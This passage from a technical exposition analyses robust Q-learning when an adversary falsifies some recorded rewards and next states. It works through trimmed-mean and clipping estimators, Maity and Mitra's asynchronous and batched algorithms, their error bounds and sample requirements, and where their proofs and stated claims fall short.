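| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes environments in which a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. Every honest record for the pair is then identical, so the median equals the true reward whenever honest records are in the majority. Maity and Mitra point this out in their paper on asynchronous Q-learning, and add that a learner using medians would then behave like ordinary Q-learning on uncorrupted data, with no corruption term. Their lower bound of order √ε still holds, but it is proportional to σ and is therefore 0 here.

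Exact recovery also takes little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half of M records are false is at most exp(−2M(1/2 − ε)²). At ε = 0.01, ten records bring it below 1%. The method works for any ε below 1/2, but only if honest rewards are free of noise. This is true in many simulated games but generally not for human ratings.

### Clipping to a known range

If every honest reward is known to lie between −r and r, the learner can clip all recorded rewards to that interval and take the ordinary average. A clipped false reward differs from μ by at most 2r, so under Huber contamination the bias is at most 2εr. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, prove a high-probability error bound of order 2r·(ε + √(log(8/δ)/M)).

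At ε = 0.01 and r = 1, the bias is at most 0.02. Under finite variance, the trimmed mean's corruption term is of order σ√ε = 0.1σ, which is smaller than 0.02 only if σ is below 0.2. In general, the trimmed mean has the smaller term when σ < 2r√ε, that is, when honest rewards vary little compared with their possible range.

This comparison ignores a large constant. Lugosi and Mendelson's explicit bound is 10σ√ζ, which at ε = 0.01 approaches 10σ√0.08 ≈ 2.8σ as M grows. Clipping to [−1, 1] therefore has the smaller proven bound unless σ is below about 0.007. The trimmed mean's actual error is usually much smaller than its bound. Suppose honest rewards are normally distributed, M = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and the adversary makes 1% of the rewards enormous. The cut-offs fall at about 1.37σ above the mean and 1.31σ below it, and the estimate is off by only about 0.02σ on average. A less favourable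 distribution could make the error larger.

Oliveira and colleagues show that if honest rewards happen to be bounded, the trimmed mean achieves an error of order rε without knowing r. This complicates Maity and Mitra's explanation that the improvement from √ε to ε comes from using the known range. Knowing the range still gives a much smaller constant and allows a simpler estimator. Clipping requires neither ε nor δ and can run on a stored sum and a count, whereas a trimmed mean needs the sorted data.

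Clipping is therefore preferable when the range follows from the design of the system, as with ratings from 1 to 5 or a game that pays 0 or 1. It is dangerous when the range is a guess. If an honest reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, clipping at 10 reduces the estimated mean from 1 to 0.1, even on clean data, and more samples do not help. A range that is far too wide lets the adversary shift the mean too far. With r = 1,000 and σ = 1, the bias of the clipped mean can reach 20 at ε = 0.01, and even the pessimistic 2.8σ is much better.

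In an intermediate case, rewards have no known range but the user knows that their mean square is at most s². Clipping at ±B changes the mean of the uncorrupted rewards by at most s²/B, and corrupted rewards add an error of at most ε(B + s). With B = s/√ε, the total error is at most 2s√ε + εs, or 0.21s at ε = 0.01, so a fixed cut-off achieves the √ε order with a small constant. However, this bound grows with the size of the mean, because s includes it. For rewards that vary by 1 around 1,000, s is about 1,000 and the bound is 210, while the trimmed mean's bound depends only on the spread.

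### How much corruption and how little data

The lower cut-off must be below the upper one, so the trimming level must stay below 1/2. In Lugosi and Mendelson's version, which covers strong contamination, this requires 8ε < 1/2, or ε < 1/16. Maity and Mitra state the same limit in the 2024 paper.

To allow for the random number of false samples under Huber contamination, Maity and Mitra run the estimator with a larger corruption fraction, 3ε/2 + 16·log(8/δ)/M. Putting this into the formula gives a trimming level of

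ζ = 8·(3ε/2 + 16·log(8/δ)/M) + 24·log(8/δ)/M = 12ε + 152·log(8/δ)/M.

For ζ to be below 1/2, ε must be below 1/24, about 4.2%. At ε = δ = 0.01, log(8/δ) is 6.68, so 1,016/M must be less than 0.38, which requires at least 2,674 samples. Maity and Mitra's asynchronous paper has log(4/δ) in one place instead of log(8/δ), which reduces the minimum to 2,441.

These conditions are stricter than those printed with the theorem. In the batching paper, the theorem requires only that δ be at least 8e^(−M/2), which 14 samples satisfy at δ = 0.01. The accompanying text also requires the enlarged corruption fraction to be at most 1/8, because ζ has to be a fraction. But any ζ above 1/2 would put the lower cut-off above the upper one, and the algorithm explicitly requires the opposite. ζ must therefore be below 1/2, which requires an enlarged fraction below 1/16.

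| Version | Contamination | Limit on ε | Samples needed at ε = δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and Mendelson | Strong | 1/16 | 343 |
| Maity and Mitra, asynchronous paper | Huber | 1/24 | 2,441 |
| Maity and Mitra, batching paper | Huber | 1/24 | 2,674 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Strong | 1/2 | A few hundred at most |

The Huber adversary is the weaker one, yet its versions need the most data because their allowance for an unlucky number of false samples is loose. With 600 samples and ε = 0.01, the chance of more than 13 false ones is under 0.5% under the exact binomial distribution. Using 13/600 as the corruption fraction gives a trimming level of about 0.44, so 600 samples are enough. The last row of the table gives no numerical guarantee, although it looks the most generous, because Oliveira and colleagues leave the constant in their bound unspecified.

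The required number of samples grows slowly as δ shrinks, to about 9,100 at δ = 10⁻⁹ for the batching version. It grows quickly as ε approaches the limit, to about 50,800 at ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.01. Each state-action pair needs this many samples of its own. In the earlier two-state example, where the least-visited pairs each take up 1% of the steps, collecting 2,674 samples of such a pair takes about 267,000 steps.

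Meeting the condition makes the estimator well defined but does not ensure accuracy. With ζ just below 1/2, both cut-offs lie near the median of the first half, and the bound 10σ√ζ is about 7σ. With unlimited data at ε = 0.01, the Huber version's bound falls to 10σ√0.12 ≈ 3.5σ. If honest rewards lie between −1 and 1, always guessing 0 is never wrong by more than 1, so this bound is informative only when σ is below about 0.29. Even with unlimited data, the bound falls to σ only if ε is at most 1/1,200.

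The user must also know ε or an upper bound on it. With an upper bound, the guarantee holds with that bound in place of ε, so overestimating ε fourfold doubles the corruption term. Oliveira and colleagues consider it unclear whether this knowledge is necessary, whereas every estimator with an error of this order must take δ into account unless the user assumes more than finite variance. All these results also assume that the uncorrupted samples are independent. For correlated data from a single path, work on temporal-difference learning uses a different robust estimator, the median of means.

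## Building a Q-learning algorithm that tolerates falsified rewards

A trimmed mean estimates the average reward of one state-action pair from a record of fixed length. Q-learning needs such an average for every pair at each update, while the records are still growing. In 2024, Maity and Mitra combined the trimmed mean with Q-learning for synchronous sampling. Their 2026 paper extends the method to a learner that sees one pair at a time, then to rewards of unknown scale, and finally to a single correlated path.

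### Samples for every pair in every round

Ordinary Q-learning uses each recorded reward once, in the target of a single update. The 2024 algorithm stores it instead. In round t the learner does the following for each pair (s,a):

1. Add the new recorded reward to the pair's history.
2. Compute the trimmed mean of the whole history.
3. If the result is larger in size than a threshold G_t, pull it back to G_t or −G_t. Call the outcome r̃.
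4. Update Q(s,a) as in ordinary Q-learning, with r̃ in place of the recorded reward.

In the earlier example, a reward of 1 recorded as 1,001 raised an entry from 4 to 104.24. Here the algorithm adds the 1,001 to its reward history. If the history is long and consists mostly of uncorrupted rewards with a mean of 1, the trimmed mean stays near 1 and the entry rises to about 4.24. The algorithm is still model-free because it estimates mean rewards but not transition probabilities.

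The paper assumes strong contamination. Each round adds one reward to the history of every state-action pair, so the fraction of false rewards in any pair's history never exceeds ε. The error bound for the trimmed mean therefore applies in every round once the history is long enough.

The threshold starts at 2r̄, where r̄ is a known limit on the size of honest rewards. After the first 2·log(4/δ₁) rounds it becomes

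G_t = C·r̄·(√(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε) + r̄.

C is the constant in the trimmed mean's error bound, and δ₁ is the failure probability allowed for a single estimate. It equals δ divided by the product of 2, the number of pairs and T. The first part of G_t is the largest error the estimator should make, and the second is the largest possible mean reward. An estimate can therefore exceed G_t only if the estimator has failed.

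With the step size α = log T/((1−γ)T), this algorithm achieves the three-part error bound given earlier, which in short is

Õ(1/√T) + O(√ε),

where the tilde hides logarithms.

The paper's abstract gives the corruption term as O(ε), but the theorem gives O(√ε), which is ten times larger at ε = 0.01. The proof supports only the O(√ε) term. An error of order ε is still attainable for bounded rewards, which most of the paper assumes, for example by clipping rewards to the known range. Maity and Mitra conjecture that an error of order r̄√ε is unavoidable, because r̄² serves as the variance of rewards between −r̄ and r̄. That argument fails for bounded rewards because it relies on a hard example with uncorrupted rewards of size r̄/√ε, which lie outside that range. It does hold for unbounded rewards with finite variance. The last part of the paper extends the theorem to such rewards by redefining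 r̄ as the larger of two known limits, one on the means and one on the standard deviation, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### One pair at a time

Robust Async-Q, the first algorithm in the 2026 paper, works with asynchronous sampling. In its basic version, each step draws a state independently from the behaviour policy's long-run distribution, and the policy then selects an action. The algorithm updates only the history and table entry for that state-action pair.

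This requires a weaker adversary than the one in strong contamination, which could use its whole allowance on a single state-action pair. In the two-state example, each "move" pair accounts for 1% of the steps, so at ε = 0.01 the adversary could falsify nearly every reward for one of them. Maity and Mitra instead assume Huber contamination, where a coin flip determines whether each reward is falsified, so the expected share of false rewards is ε in every pair's history.

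The trimmed mean is still not enough on its own. Suppose a problem has 4,000 state-action pairs and ε = 0.01. The first recorded reward will be false for about 40 of the pairs, and no estimator can correct a record that contains only one reward. Longer records reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because the error bound holds only with a stated probability. When the bound fails, the adversary can make the estimate arbitrarily large. Each entry in the Q-table is used to compute the targets for other entries, so one such estimate can corrupt much of the table.

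The algorithm handles short records with a burn-in time,

T̄ = (104/(3λ_min)) · log(8 · (number of pairs) · T/δ₁), with δ₁ = δ/(4T),

and failed estimates with an adaptive threshold. G_t is 0 up to step T̄, and from then on

G_t = C·σ̄·(√(4·log(8/δ₁)/(3·λ_min·t)) + √ε) + σ̃.

Here σ̄ is a known upper bound on the standard deviation of honest rewards, and σ̃ is the larger of σ̄ and the upper bound on mean rewards. The rest is the same as in the synchronous algorithm, except that an estimate that exceeds the threshold is replaced by 0. During the burn-in, every nonzero estimate exceeds the threshold. The Q-table starts at 0, so it stays at 0 during this period, and the learner only collects rewards.

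For example, suppose 4,000 pairs are visited equally often, so that λ_min = 1/4,000, with T = 10⁸ and δ = 0.05. Then δ₁ is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, the logarithm in the formula is 51.6, and the burn-in lasts about 7.2 million steps. That is 7% of the run, or roughly 1,800 visits per pair.

The burn-in is also too short. A trimmed mean requires the lower cut-off to lie below the upper one, which at ε = 0.01 and this δ₁ takes about 9,700 rewards per pair, or 39 million steps on average. The burn-in formula uses the weaker condition printed with the trimmed-mean theorem. A burn-in of about 52 million steps would be long enough, even for pairs that receive only three quarters of their expected visits. This would not change the order of the final bound, but half of the run would pass before the first real update.

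The threshold is so loose relative to the rewards that it catches only gross failures of the estimator. If means and standard deviations are at most 1 and C is 100, a value that Maity and Mitra consider sufficient, G_t is about 25 at the end of the original burn-in and 15 at the end of the run. At ε = 0.01, it can never fall below 11.

### What the asynchronous theorem guarantees

With the step size α = log T/(λ_min(1−γ)T), Maity and Mitra prove that the largest error after T steps is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of order

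‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞/T + σ̃/(λ_min^(3/2) (1−γ)^(5/2) √T) + σ̃√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)),

without logarithms. As in the synchronous case, the size of the false rewards appears nowhere.

The new factor 1/λ_min makes the corruption term very large. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and σ̃ = 1, the term is 0.1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 100, although no true value exceeds 10. With 4,000 equally visited pairs, the term drops to 1 only when ε is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that rate, a run of 10⁸ steps would contain 0.06 false rewards on average, so for a problem of this size the theorem gives a useful bound only when the data contain almost no false rewards.

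Maity and Mitra attribute the factor to the harm an adversary does by corrupting the rewards of the least-visited state-action pair. This explanation fits strong contamination better than the theorem's Huber model, in which every pair has the same expected share of false rewards, however rarely it is visited. The factor comes from a loose bound in the proof, and the batching method in the next section avoids it.

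### How the proof works

The first step is to find a lower bound on the number of visits to each state-action pair. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms is likely to be from its mean, implies that with high probability every pair has at least ¾·λ_min·t visits at every step t after the burn-in.

After the burn-in, the trimmed mean has enough rewards for a known error bound to apply. This bound must hold at every step for the proof to work, so the algorithm divides the allowed failure probability by 4T. With probability at least 1−δ/2, every estimate after the burn-in is close enough to its true mean to stay below the threshold G_t. In that case, the algorithm rejects none of these estimates, so the threshold does not distort the ones that enter the table.

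The threshold does its work in the next step, which bounds the table with certainty. By construction, no accepted estimate exceeds 3Cσ̃ in size. Suppose that every entry is so far at most X = 3Cσ̃/(1−γ). An updated entry is then at most

(1−α)X + α(3Cσ̃ + γX) = X,

because 3Cσ̃ equals (1−γ)X. The table therefore never leaves the range from −X to X, whatever the adversary inserts. With C = 100, σ̃ = 1 and γ = 0.9, X is 3,000.

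This certainty matters for the treatment of noise. Each update uses one observed next state in place of an average over next states. The resulting errors average to zero given the past, and a sequence of running totals of such errors is called a martingale. For a total of n errors, the i-th of which never exceeds c_i in size, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

|total| ≤ √(2 · log(2/δ) · (c₁² + … + c_n²)) with probability at least 1−δ.

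The size of each error depends on the current table, which false rewards influence. In ordinary Q-learning with bounded rewards, the limits c_i follow directly from the bound on the rewards. Here they must come from the threshold, because a bound that holds only with high probability does not meet the condition of the inequality.

Errors in the reward estimates need separate treatment. Two successive estimates for a state-action pair share almost all of their data, so we can't expect their errors to cancel. The proof therefore adds up the sizes of the errors, weighted by how much of each remains after later updates. This step also introduces the factor 1/λ_min, because the proof counts an estimation error for every pair at every step, although a pair's entry changes only when the learner visits that pair.

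Finally, the contraction of the Bellman operator ties the parts together. If Δ bounds the accumulated noise and estimation error at every step, then induction on t gives

‖Q_t − Q*‖∞ ≤ (1 − αλ_min(1−γ))ᵗ · ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞ + Δ/(1−γ).

The bracket combines three effects. At each step the learner visits a given pair with probability at least λ_min, the visit moves the entry a fraction α of the way to its target, and the target is closer to the truth by a factor of γ. With the prescribed α, the bracket raised to the power T is at most 1/T.

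The proof in fact delivers a somewhat better result than the theorem. Without logarithms and constants, its statistical term is a sum of two parts:

- noise from the next states: σ̃/(λ_min (1−γ)^(5/2) √T)
- error in the reward estimates: σ̃/(λ_min^(3/2) (1−γ)² √T)

The theorem's bound is the product of the worse power of each factor. At λ_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the sum is smaller than this product by a factor of 2.4. More importantly, the noise part has the same powers of λ_min and 1−γ that Qu and Wierman found for true data. The only addition is a further factor of 1/√λ_min, which comes from estimating rewards separately.

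The constants are as discouraging as those for uncorrupted data. With 4,000 pairs, 10⁸ steps, γ = 0.9 and C = 100, the bound on the noise part alone is about five million.

### Rewards of unknown scale

Robust Async-Q needs σ̄ and σ̃ for its threshold. A user who faces an unfamiliar system may know neither. The second algorithm of the 2026 paper, Robust Async-RAQ (for "reward-agnostic"), replaces both with a growing function of time, tᵖ, where p is a whole number of at least 1:

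G̃_t = C·tᵖ·(√(4·log(8/δ₁)/(3·λ_min·t)) + √ε) + tᵖ after the burn-in.

Since σ̃ is a constant, tᵖ eventually exceeds it. For σ̃ = 1,000, this takes four steps with p = 5 and about a thousand with p = 1. Both periods are far shorter than the burn-in, during which the threshold is 0 anyway. Once tᵖ exceeds σ̃, the new threshold is higher than the old one, and on the good event the algorithm again rejects nothing.

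The new threshold makes the noise hard to bound. In the example with 4,000 pairs and p = 1, the threshold starts at about 600 million and reaches 1.9 billion by the end of the run. The bound that is certain to hold for the table grows with it, to 3C·Tᵖ/(1−γ). Applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality with limits of this size gives a noise bound proportional to Tᵖ/√T. With p = 1 this is √T, so the bound gets worse as data accumulate and provides no useful guarantee.

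Such enormous entries are possible but very unlikely. On the good event the table stays within the old bound, 3Cσ̃/(1−γ). Maity and Mitra therefore turn to an inequality that Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987 in a study of how many colours a random graph needs. It applies to a martingale with two limits on its i-th jump: a fine one, c_i, which holds with probability at least 1−r, and a coarse one, b_i, which always holds. If b_i√r ≤ c_i for every i, then with probability at least 1 − δ − 2n√r,

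|total| ≤ √(32 · log(2/δ) · (c₁² + … + c_n²)) + √r · (b₁ + … + b_n).

The first part is four times the usual bound with the fine limits. The coarse limits appear only in the second part, multiplied by √r.

The proof constructs a second sequence that copies the original's jumps but skips any larger than c_i, with a small correction to keep its average change at zero. The second sequence stops if the probability of an oversized jump, given the past, ever exceeds √r. Its jumps never exceed 2c_i, so the ordinary inequality applies to it. With probability at least 1 − 2n√r, no oversized jump or stop occurs, and the two sequences end within √r·(b₁ + … + b_n) of each other.

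In the algorithm, r equals 2δ₁T. The coarse limits are of order Tᵖ, so √r must be about T^(−(p+1)) to make their sum harmless. The algorithm achieves this with a much smaller failure probability for each estimate:

δ₁ = δ²/(512 · (number of pairs)² · T^(2p+3)).

The bounds contain δ₁ only inside logarithms, so their order does not change. But the logarithms become larger, and in the example the burn-in formula now gives 21 million steps with p = 1 and 41 million with p = 5, instead of 7 million.

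The resulting error bound is the same as Robust Async-Q's, except that σ̃^(1+1/(2p)) replaces σ̃ in the statistical term. The extra power accounts for steps after the burn-in when tᵖ is still below σ̃. If tᵖ grows past σ̃ during the burn-in, as in the example, there are no such steps and the proof gives the bound without the extra power.

If the guarantee only has to hold with high probability, a simpler option is for the learner to use no threshold after the burn-in. The proof compares the learner's table with a second table, computed from the same data with the original threshold G_t. The bound for Robust Async-Q applies to this second table. Only the proof uses σ̃, so the learner doesn't need to know it. On the good event, G_t rejects nothing, so the two tables are identical. The learner's table therefore satisfies the original bound with the original probability, without tᵖ, the smaller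 δ₁ or the Shamir–Spencer inequality.

The growing threshold adds a limit on the error when the good event fails. Without any threshold, a rare failure can be so large that the average error has no upper limit. With p = 1, no entry in the example's table can exceed 3 × 10¹¹. A failure probability of 10⁻¹³ would then reduce the contribution of such failures to the average error to about 0.03, but would also make the logarithms larger.

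### A single correlated path

So far each state has been an independent draw. On a real trajectory, the next state depends on the current one, and both the visit counts and the martingale argument need repair. The third version of the algorithm uses only one record in every K and skips the others, where

K = (mixing time τ) × log₂(2T/δ), with the logarithm rounded up.

In the two-state example the mixing time is 18 steps. For T = 10⁸ and δ = 0.05 the logarithm rounds up to 32, so K = 18 × 32 = 576 and the learner uses about 174,000 of its 100 million records. Maity and Mitra write τ for this spacing K, not for the mixing time.

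The spacing makes the remaining records almost independent. The bound on the starting point's influence halves with each further mixing time, so after 32 mixing times it is at most 2⁻³². A coupling argument extends this to the whole run by constructing a sequence of independent draws from the long-run distribution that matches the learner's kept records exactly with probability at least 1−δ/2. When the two sequences match, the algorithm produces the same table from either, and the theorem for independent draws applies with T/K steps instead of T.

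The statistical term therefore grows by a factor of √K, which equals √τ up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, √K is 24, whereas √18 is 4.2. The corruption term does not change, because a smaller sample contains the same expected share of false rewards. The theorem assumes that the path starts in its long-run distribution, which Maity and Mitra describe as a convenience. The learner must also know or estimate the mixing time.

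For the reward estimates, this spacing wastes data. The model assumes that reward noise is independent across steps and of everything else, so the uncorrupted rewards of a given state-action pair are independent draws even on a correlated path, and a trimmed mean could use all of them. In the example, the least-visited pairs would each contribute about a million rewards instead of 1,700. The proof would need a different argument for the visit counts, and the updates would still have to be spaced apart.

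### How closely the statistical term matches clean data

In the slides for the 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra state that the statistical term matches known rates for ordinary Q-learning, citing Wainwright; Qu and Wierman; and Li, Cai and colleagues. For synchronous sampling, the term matches Wainwright's bound up to logarithmic factors, but not the sharper bound of Li, Cai and colleagues.

On a single path, only the dependence on T matches the sharpest clean-data bound, which Li, Cai and colleagues also proved. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each difference multiplies the number of steps in the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, λ_min = 0.01 and K = 576.

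| Factor in the error | Robust version, single path | Sharpest bound for true data | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1/√T | 1/√T | None |
| Effective horizon | (1−γ)^(−5/2) | (1−γ)^(−2) | × 10 |
| Least-visited pair | λ_min^(−3/2) | λ_min^(−1/2) | × 10,000 |
| Mixing | √K | None, apart from an initial period | × 576 |

Together the differences amount to a factor of nearly 60 million. This factor applies even at ε = 0, so the robust algorithm and its proof give a guarantee that much weaker on data that turn out to be clean. The error bound is larger than Qu and Wierman's older one only by a factor of 1/√λ_min, ignoring logarithms.

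The comparison is not entirely fair, because the clean-data theorems assume bounded rewards, while Maity and Mitra allow any rewards with finite variance. But heavy tails cannot explain the differences, because they do not raise the order of the trimmed mean's statistical error. The extra powers of λ_min seem to come from the proof instead. If the proof counted the estimation errors for a state-action pair only when the learner visits that pair, the part of the bound due to reward estimates should grow as λ_min^(−1/2), as in the sharpest clean-data bound. The noise part would still grow as λ_min^(−1).

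Maity and Mitra's lay summary on the conference website claims more than the theorems prove. They write that their approach finds the best path "at the same speed as if they were processing entirely flawless data", but the speed is the same only in its dependence on T. The learner also may not find the best policy, because the corruption term remains however long it runs.

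## Falsified next states, and updating in batches

Robust Async-Q filters the rewards but uses the recorded next states without checking them. A single false next state does limited harm because it affects the target only through the learner's own Q-table, but repeated errors accumulate.

Suppose that state A pays 1 at every step and always leads back to itself, while state B pays 0 forever. At γ = 0.9 their true values are 10 and 0. With probability 0.01, an adversary records B as the state that follows A. Ordinary Q-learning then settles where

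V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V(A),

which gives 9.17. If the adversary instead recorded the reward as 0 equally often, V(A) would settle at 9.9. The false next states cost 0.83 and the false rewards only 0.1, because a false next state wipes out all later rewards from the target and not just one. At γ = 0.99, where the true value is 100, the two errors are about 50 and 1.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), so false next states shift the average target by at most γε/(1−γ). By the contraction argument, the final error is at most this shift times the effective horizon, or γε/(1−γ)². Ordinary Q-learning stays within this limit without any defence if the rewards are true. False rewards break the limit by widening the range of values in the table. Once a false reward has raised an entry to 104.24, as in the earlier example, every record that falsely gives that entry's state as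 the next state passes most of the excess to another state-action pair. A defence against both kinds of corruption must therefore keep the table's values within a fixed range.

### One update per epoch

Maity and Mitra do this in their batching paper with an algorithm called BR-Async-Q. In their model, each reward is false with probability ε_R, and each recorded next state is false with probability ε_Y. The two kinds of corruption may be correlated, and the adversary may choose the false values based on everything that has happened so far. The learner always sees the current state and action correctly.

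The algorithm divides the T steps into K epochs of H steps each. In every epoch the learner does the following:

1. Freeze the table. At each step, file two numbers under the current pair: the recorded reward and the look-ahead value, which is the largest entry in the frozen table for the recorded next state.
2. For each pair, compute the trimmed mean of the epoch's rewards, and pull it back to G or −G if it is larger in size than G.
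3. For each pair, clip the look-ahead values to the range from −B to B and average them.
4. Update every entry once: Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[reward estimate + γ · look-ahead estimate].

If a pair receives no visits during an epoch, both of its estimates are 0. The thresholds are

G = C·σ̄·(√(2·log(8/δ₁)/(λ_min·H)) + √ε_R) + σ̃ and B = 3Cσ̃/(1−γ),

with C, σ̄ and σ̃ as in Robust Async-Q and δ₁ equal to δ divided by 4T times the number of pairs. The number of epochs is 2·log T/(1−γ), rounded up, which makes the prescribed step size just under 1/2. With T = 10⁸ and γ = 0.9, the learner updates its table only 369 times.

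In the earlier two-state table, the largest entries are 5 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. During one epoch the learner makes 10,000 moves from state 1, each earning 1 and leading to state 2. The adversary changes 100 of the recorded rewards to 1,001 and 100 of the recorded next states to state 1. The trimmed mean of the rewards is still 1. The look-ahead values are 6 in 9,900 cases and 5 in the other 100, so they average 5.99. The target is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 5.99 = 6.391 instead of 6.4, and with α = 1/2 the entry rises from 4 to 5.196 instead of 5.2.

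Because the table is frozen during each epoch, the uncorrupted look-ahead values for a state-action pair are independent draws with the same mean. If the table changed during the epoch, the learner would be averaging values from different tables, each dependent on earlier data.

The clipping in step 3 never changes a value. Every look-ahead value is an entry of the table, and every entry stays between −B and B by the same induction as for Robust Async-Q. The estimate meant to be robust is therefore an ordinary average, and the protection comes from the limit on the rewards, which keeps the table bounded. A share ε_Y of false values within that range can move an average by at most 2Bε_Y, so the corruption term for next states is linear in ε_Y rather than of order √ε_Y.

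Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) make a similar division in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They study environments that change in response to the learner's policy, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and their adversary can falsify both rewards and next states. Their method repeatedly solves an optimisation problem by following estimated gradients, rather than using Q-learning. They estimate the gradient that involves rewards with a robust mean, which averages only the values closest to the median. They use the ordinary average for the other gradient, which involves next states but no rewards.

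The range B is much wider than necessary. With C = 100, σ̃ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 3,000, although no true value exceeds 10. At ε_Y = 0.01, false next states could then contribute up to 540 to the proven error. Since σ̃ is a known bound on the size of mean rewards, the learner could clip its reward estimates at σ̃ instead of G. Clipping there never moves an estimate away from the true mean. By the same induction, the table then stays between −10 and 10, and the contribution falls to at most 1.8.

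### The error bound and its derivation

Maity and Mitra prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the largest error after K epochs is at most of order

‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞/T + σ̃/((1−γ)^(5/2) √(λ_min T)) + max( σ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)², σ̄√ε_R/(1−γ) ),

without logarithms in the statistical term. The proof needs only one recursion. Let e_k be the largest error in the table at the start of epoch k, and let Δ bound the error in the estimated Bellman operator for every pair and epoch. The contraction property gives

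e_(k+1) ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))·e_k + αΔ.

Each epoch removes a fraction α(1−γ) of the old error and adds at most αΔ. After K epochs, the starting error has shrunk by a factor of at least T, and the added terms contribute at most Δ/(1−γ) to the final error.

Δ combines the errors of two estimates. For the rewards, the trimmed mean's error is of order σ̄(1/√(λ_min H) + √ε_R), since every pair very probably receives at least half of λ_min·H visits per epoch. For the look-ahead values, the error is of order B(1/√(λ_min H) + ε_Y), where B contributes a factor 1/(1−γ). Dividing these errors by 1−γ gives the two corruption terms. The statistical term has an extra half power of 1/(1−γ) because the data are split into K epochs of length H = T/K, which is proportional to (1−γ)T up to a logarithmic factor.

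If ε_R = ε_Y = ε and σ̄ = σ̃, the next-state term is larger when ε/(1−γ)² > √ε/(1−γ), i.e. when ε > (1−γ)². The table uses σ̄ = σ̃ = 1 and omits constants.

| γ | ε at which the terms are equal | Reward term at ε = 0.01 | Next-state term at ε = 0.01 | Largest possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With a horizon of 100 steps, falsifying 1% of next states makes the bound as large as the largest value being estimated. When mean rewards are large compared with their noise, σ̃ exceeds σ̄ and the next-state term dominates at an even smaller ε. Maity and Mitra's simulations use γ = 0.5, so they hardly test the bound's dependence on the squared horizon.

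The statistical term improves on Qu and Wierman's by a factor of 1/√λ_min, as Maity and Mitra point out. Li, Wei and colleagues had already proved the same dependence on λ_min and 1−γ for ordinary Q-learning in 2020, using data from a correlated path. The new result is that this rate still holds when some of the data are false.

The theorem's stated condition also requires about 4 billion steps for 4,000 equally visited pairs, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The trimmed mean requires even more. At ε_R = 0.01, its cut-offs are in the right order only if each pair has about 15,600 rewards. Because the algorithm starts new records in every epoch, each epoch takes about 62 million steps, and the full run of 483 epochs takes 30 billion. The learner could instead collect these rewards once and reuse them in every epoch, since mean rewards do not depend on the table. It would then need fresh data only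 for the look-ahead values.

### How batching removes the factor 1/λ_min

Robust Async-Q's corruption term contains the factor 1/λ_min because Maity and Mitra count a reward-estimation error, here up to ασ̄√ε, for every state-action pair at every step. On average, a step removes only a fraction αλ_min(1−γ) of the error in the least-visited entry. Dividing the error added by the fraction removed puts λ_min in the denominator.

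With batching, every entry changes exactly once per epoch. Each epoch removes a fraction α(1−γ) of the existing error and adds ασ̄√ε_R. Dividing the amount added by the fraction removed gives σ̄√ε_R/(1−γ). In the two-state example, with λ_min = 0.01, γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.01 and σ̃ = σ̄ = 1, batching reduces the reward part of the corruption term from 100 to 1. With 4,000 equally visited pairs, it reduces that part from 4,000 to 1.

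The corruption term improves because the proof now adds an error only when it also counts a contraction. A proof for Robust Async-Q that counted errors visit by visit should therefore remove the factor from the corruption term as well. Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to lower variance. Averaging does reduce the statistical term, but it cannot remove the bias in the corruption term.

### An adversary who chooses when to strike

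The result depends on the coin flips. Maity and Mitra say that their adversary cannot choose when to insert values, but a strong adversary can. We can work out the consequences by simple counting, without a published theorem.

Among 4,000 pairs, the least-visited one receives at most 1/4,000 of the visits, or 0.025%. An adversary who may falsify 0.1% of all records can therefore falsify every record of that pair, since 0.1% is at least four times the pair's share. The trimmed mean then returns whatever value the adversary inserts, up to the threshold G. By contrast, the theorem's reward term at ε_R = 0.001 is only 0.32, with γ = 0.9 and σ̄ = 1.

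More generally, an adversary who concentrates all its corruption on a pair with visitation share λ falsifies a fraction ε/λ of that pair's records. Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator tolerates a fraction below 1/16, so ε must stay below λ_min/16, which is 0.0016% for 4,000 equally visited pairs. Below that limit, the reward term becomes σ̄√(ε/λ_min)/(1−γ), so it again depends on λ_min, this time because of a real attack rather than a loose proof. Corrupting an action that the behaviour policy rarely tried can still do harm, because if false rewards make a bad action look good, the learned policy takes it whenever it reaches that state.

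The bounds of Pollatos and colleagues include a factor of this kind. Although they call their model Huber contamination, they assume only that at most a fraction ε of each batch is false, and do not restrict which records those are. The errors of their gradient estimates grow in proportion to ε/b, where b is a lower limit on how often the deployed policy visits any pair. The error of the final policy grows as √ε, and they leave open whether this rate is the best possible.

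Batching also makes the final table vulnerable to corruption late in the run. With a step size of about 1/2, the last epoch determines about half of every entry. In the run of 483 epochs, an adversary who saves its whole allowance for the end can falsify the entire last epoch with ε = 0.21%. Falsifying the rewards of a single pair in that epoch takes about 15,600 records out of 30 billion. With C = 100, σ̄ = σ̃ = 1 and ε_R = 0.01, G is about 18, so these false rewards can shift the pair's entry by about 9. Keeping rewards across epochs would greatly weaken the reward attack, because the final records would be a small part of each pair's history, but it would not help against false next states.

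### What the following record reveals

Maity and Mitra introduce their problem as learning from a trajectory, where each step's next state is the following step's current state. They also assume that the learner sees every current state correctly. Together, these assumptions make a false next state harmless. If a record names state 5 as the next state but the following record begins in state 2, the learner knows that it went to state 2. It can wait one step, use the state it is then in, and avoid the next-state term.

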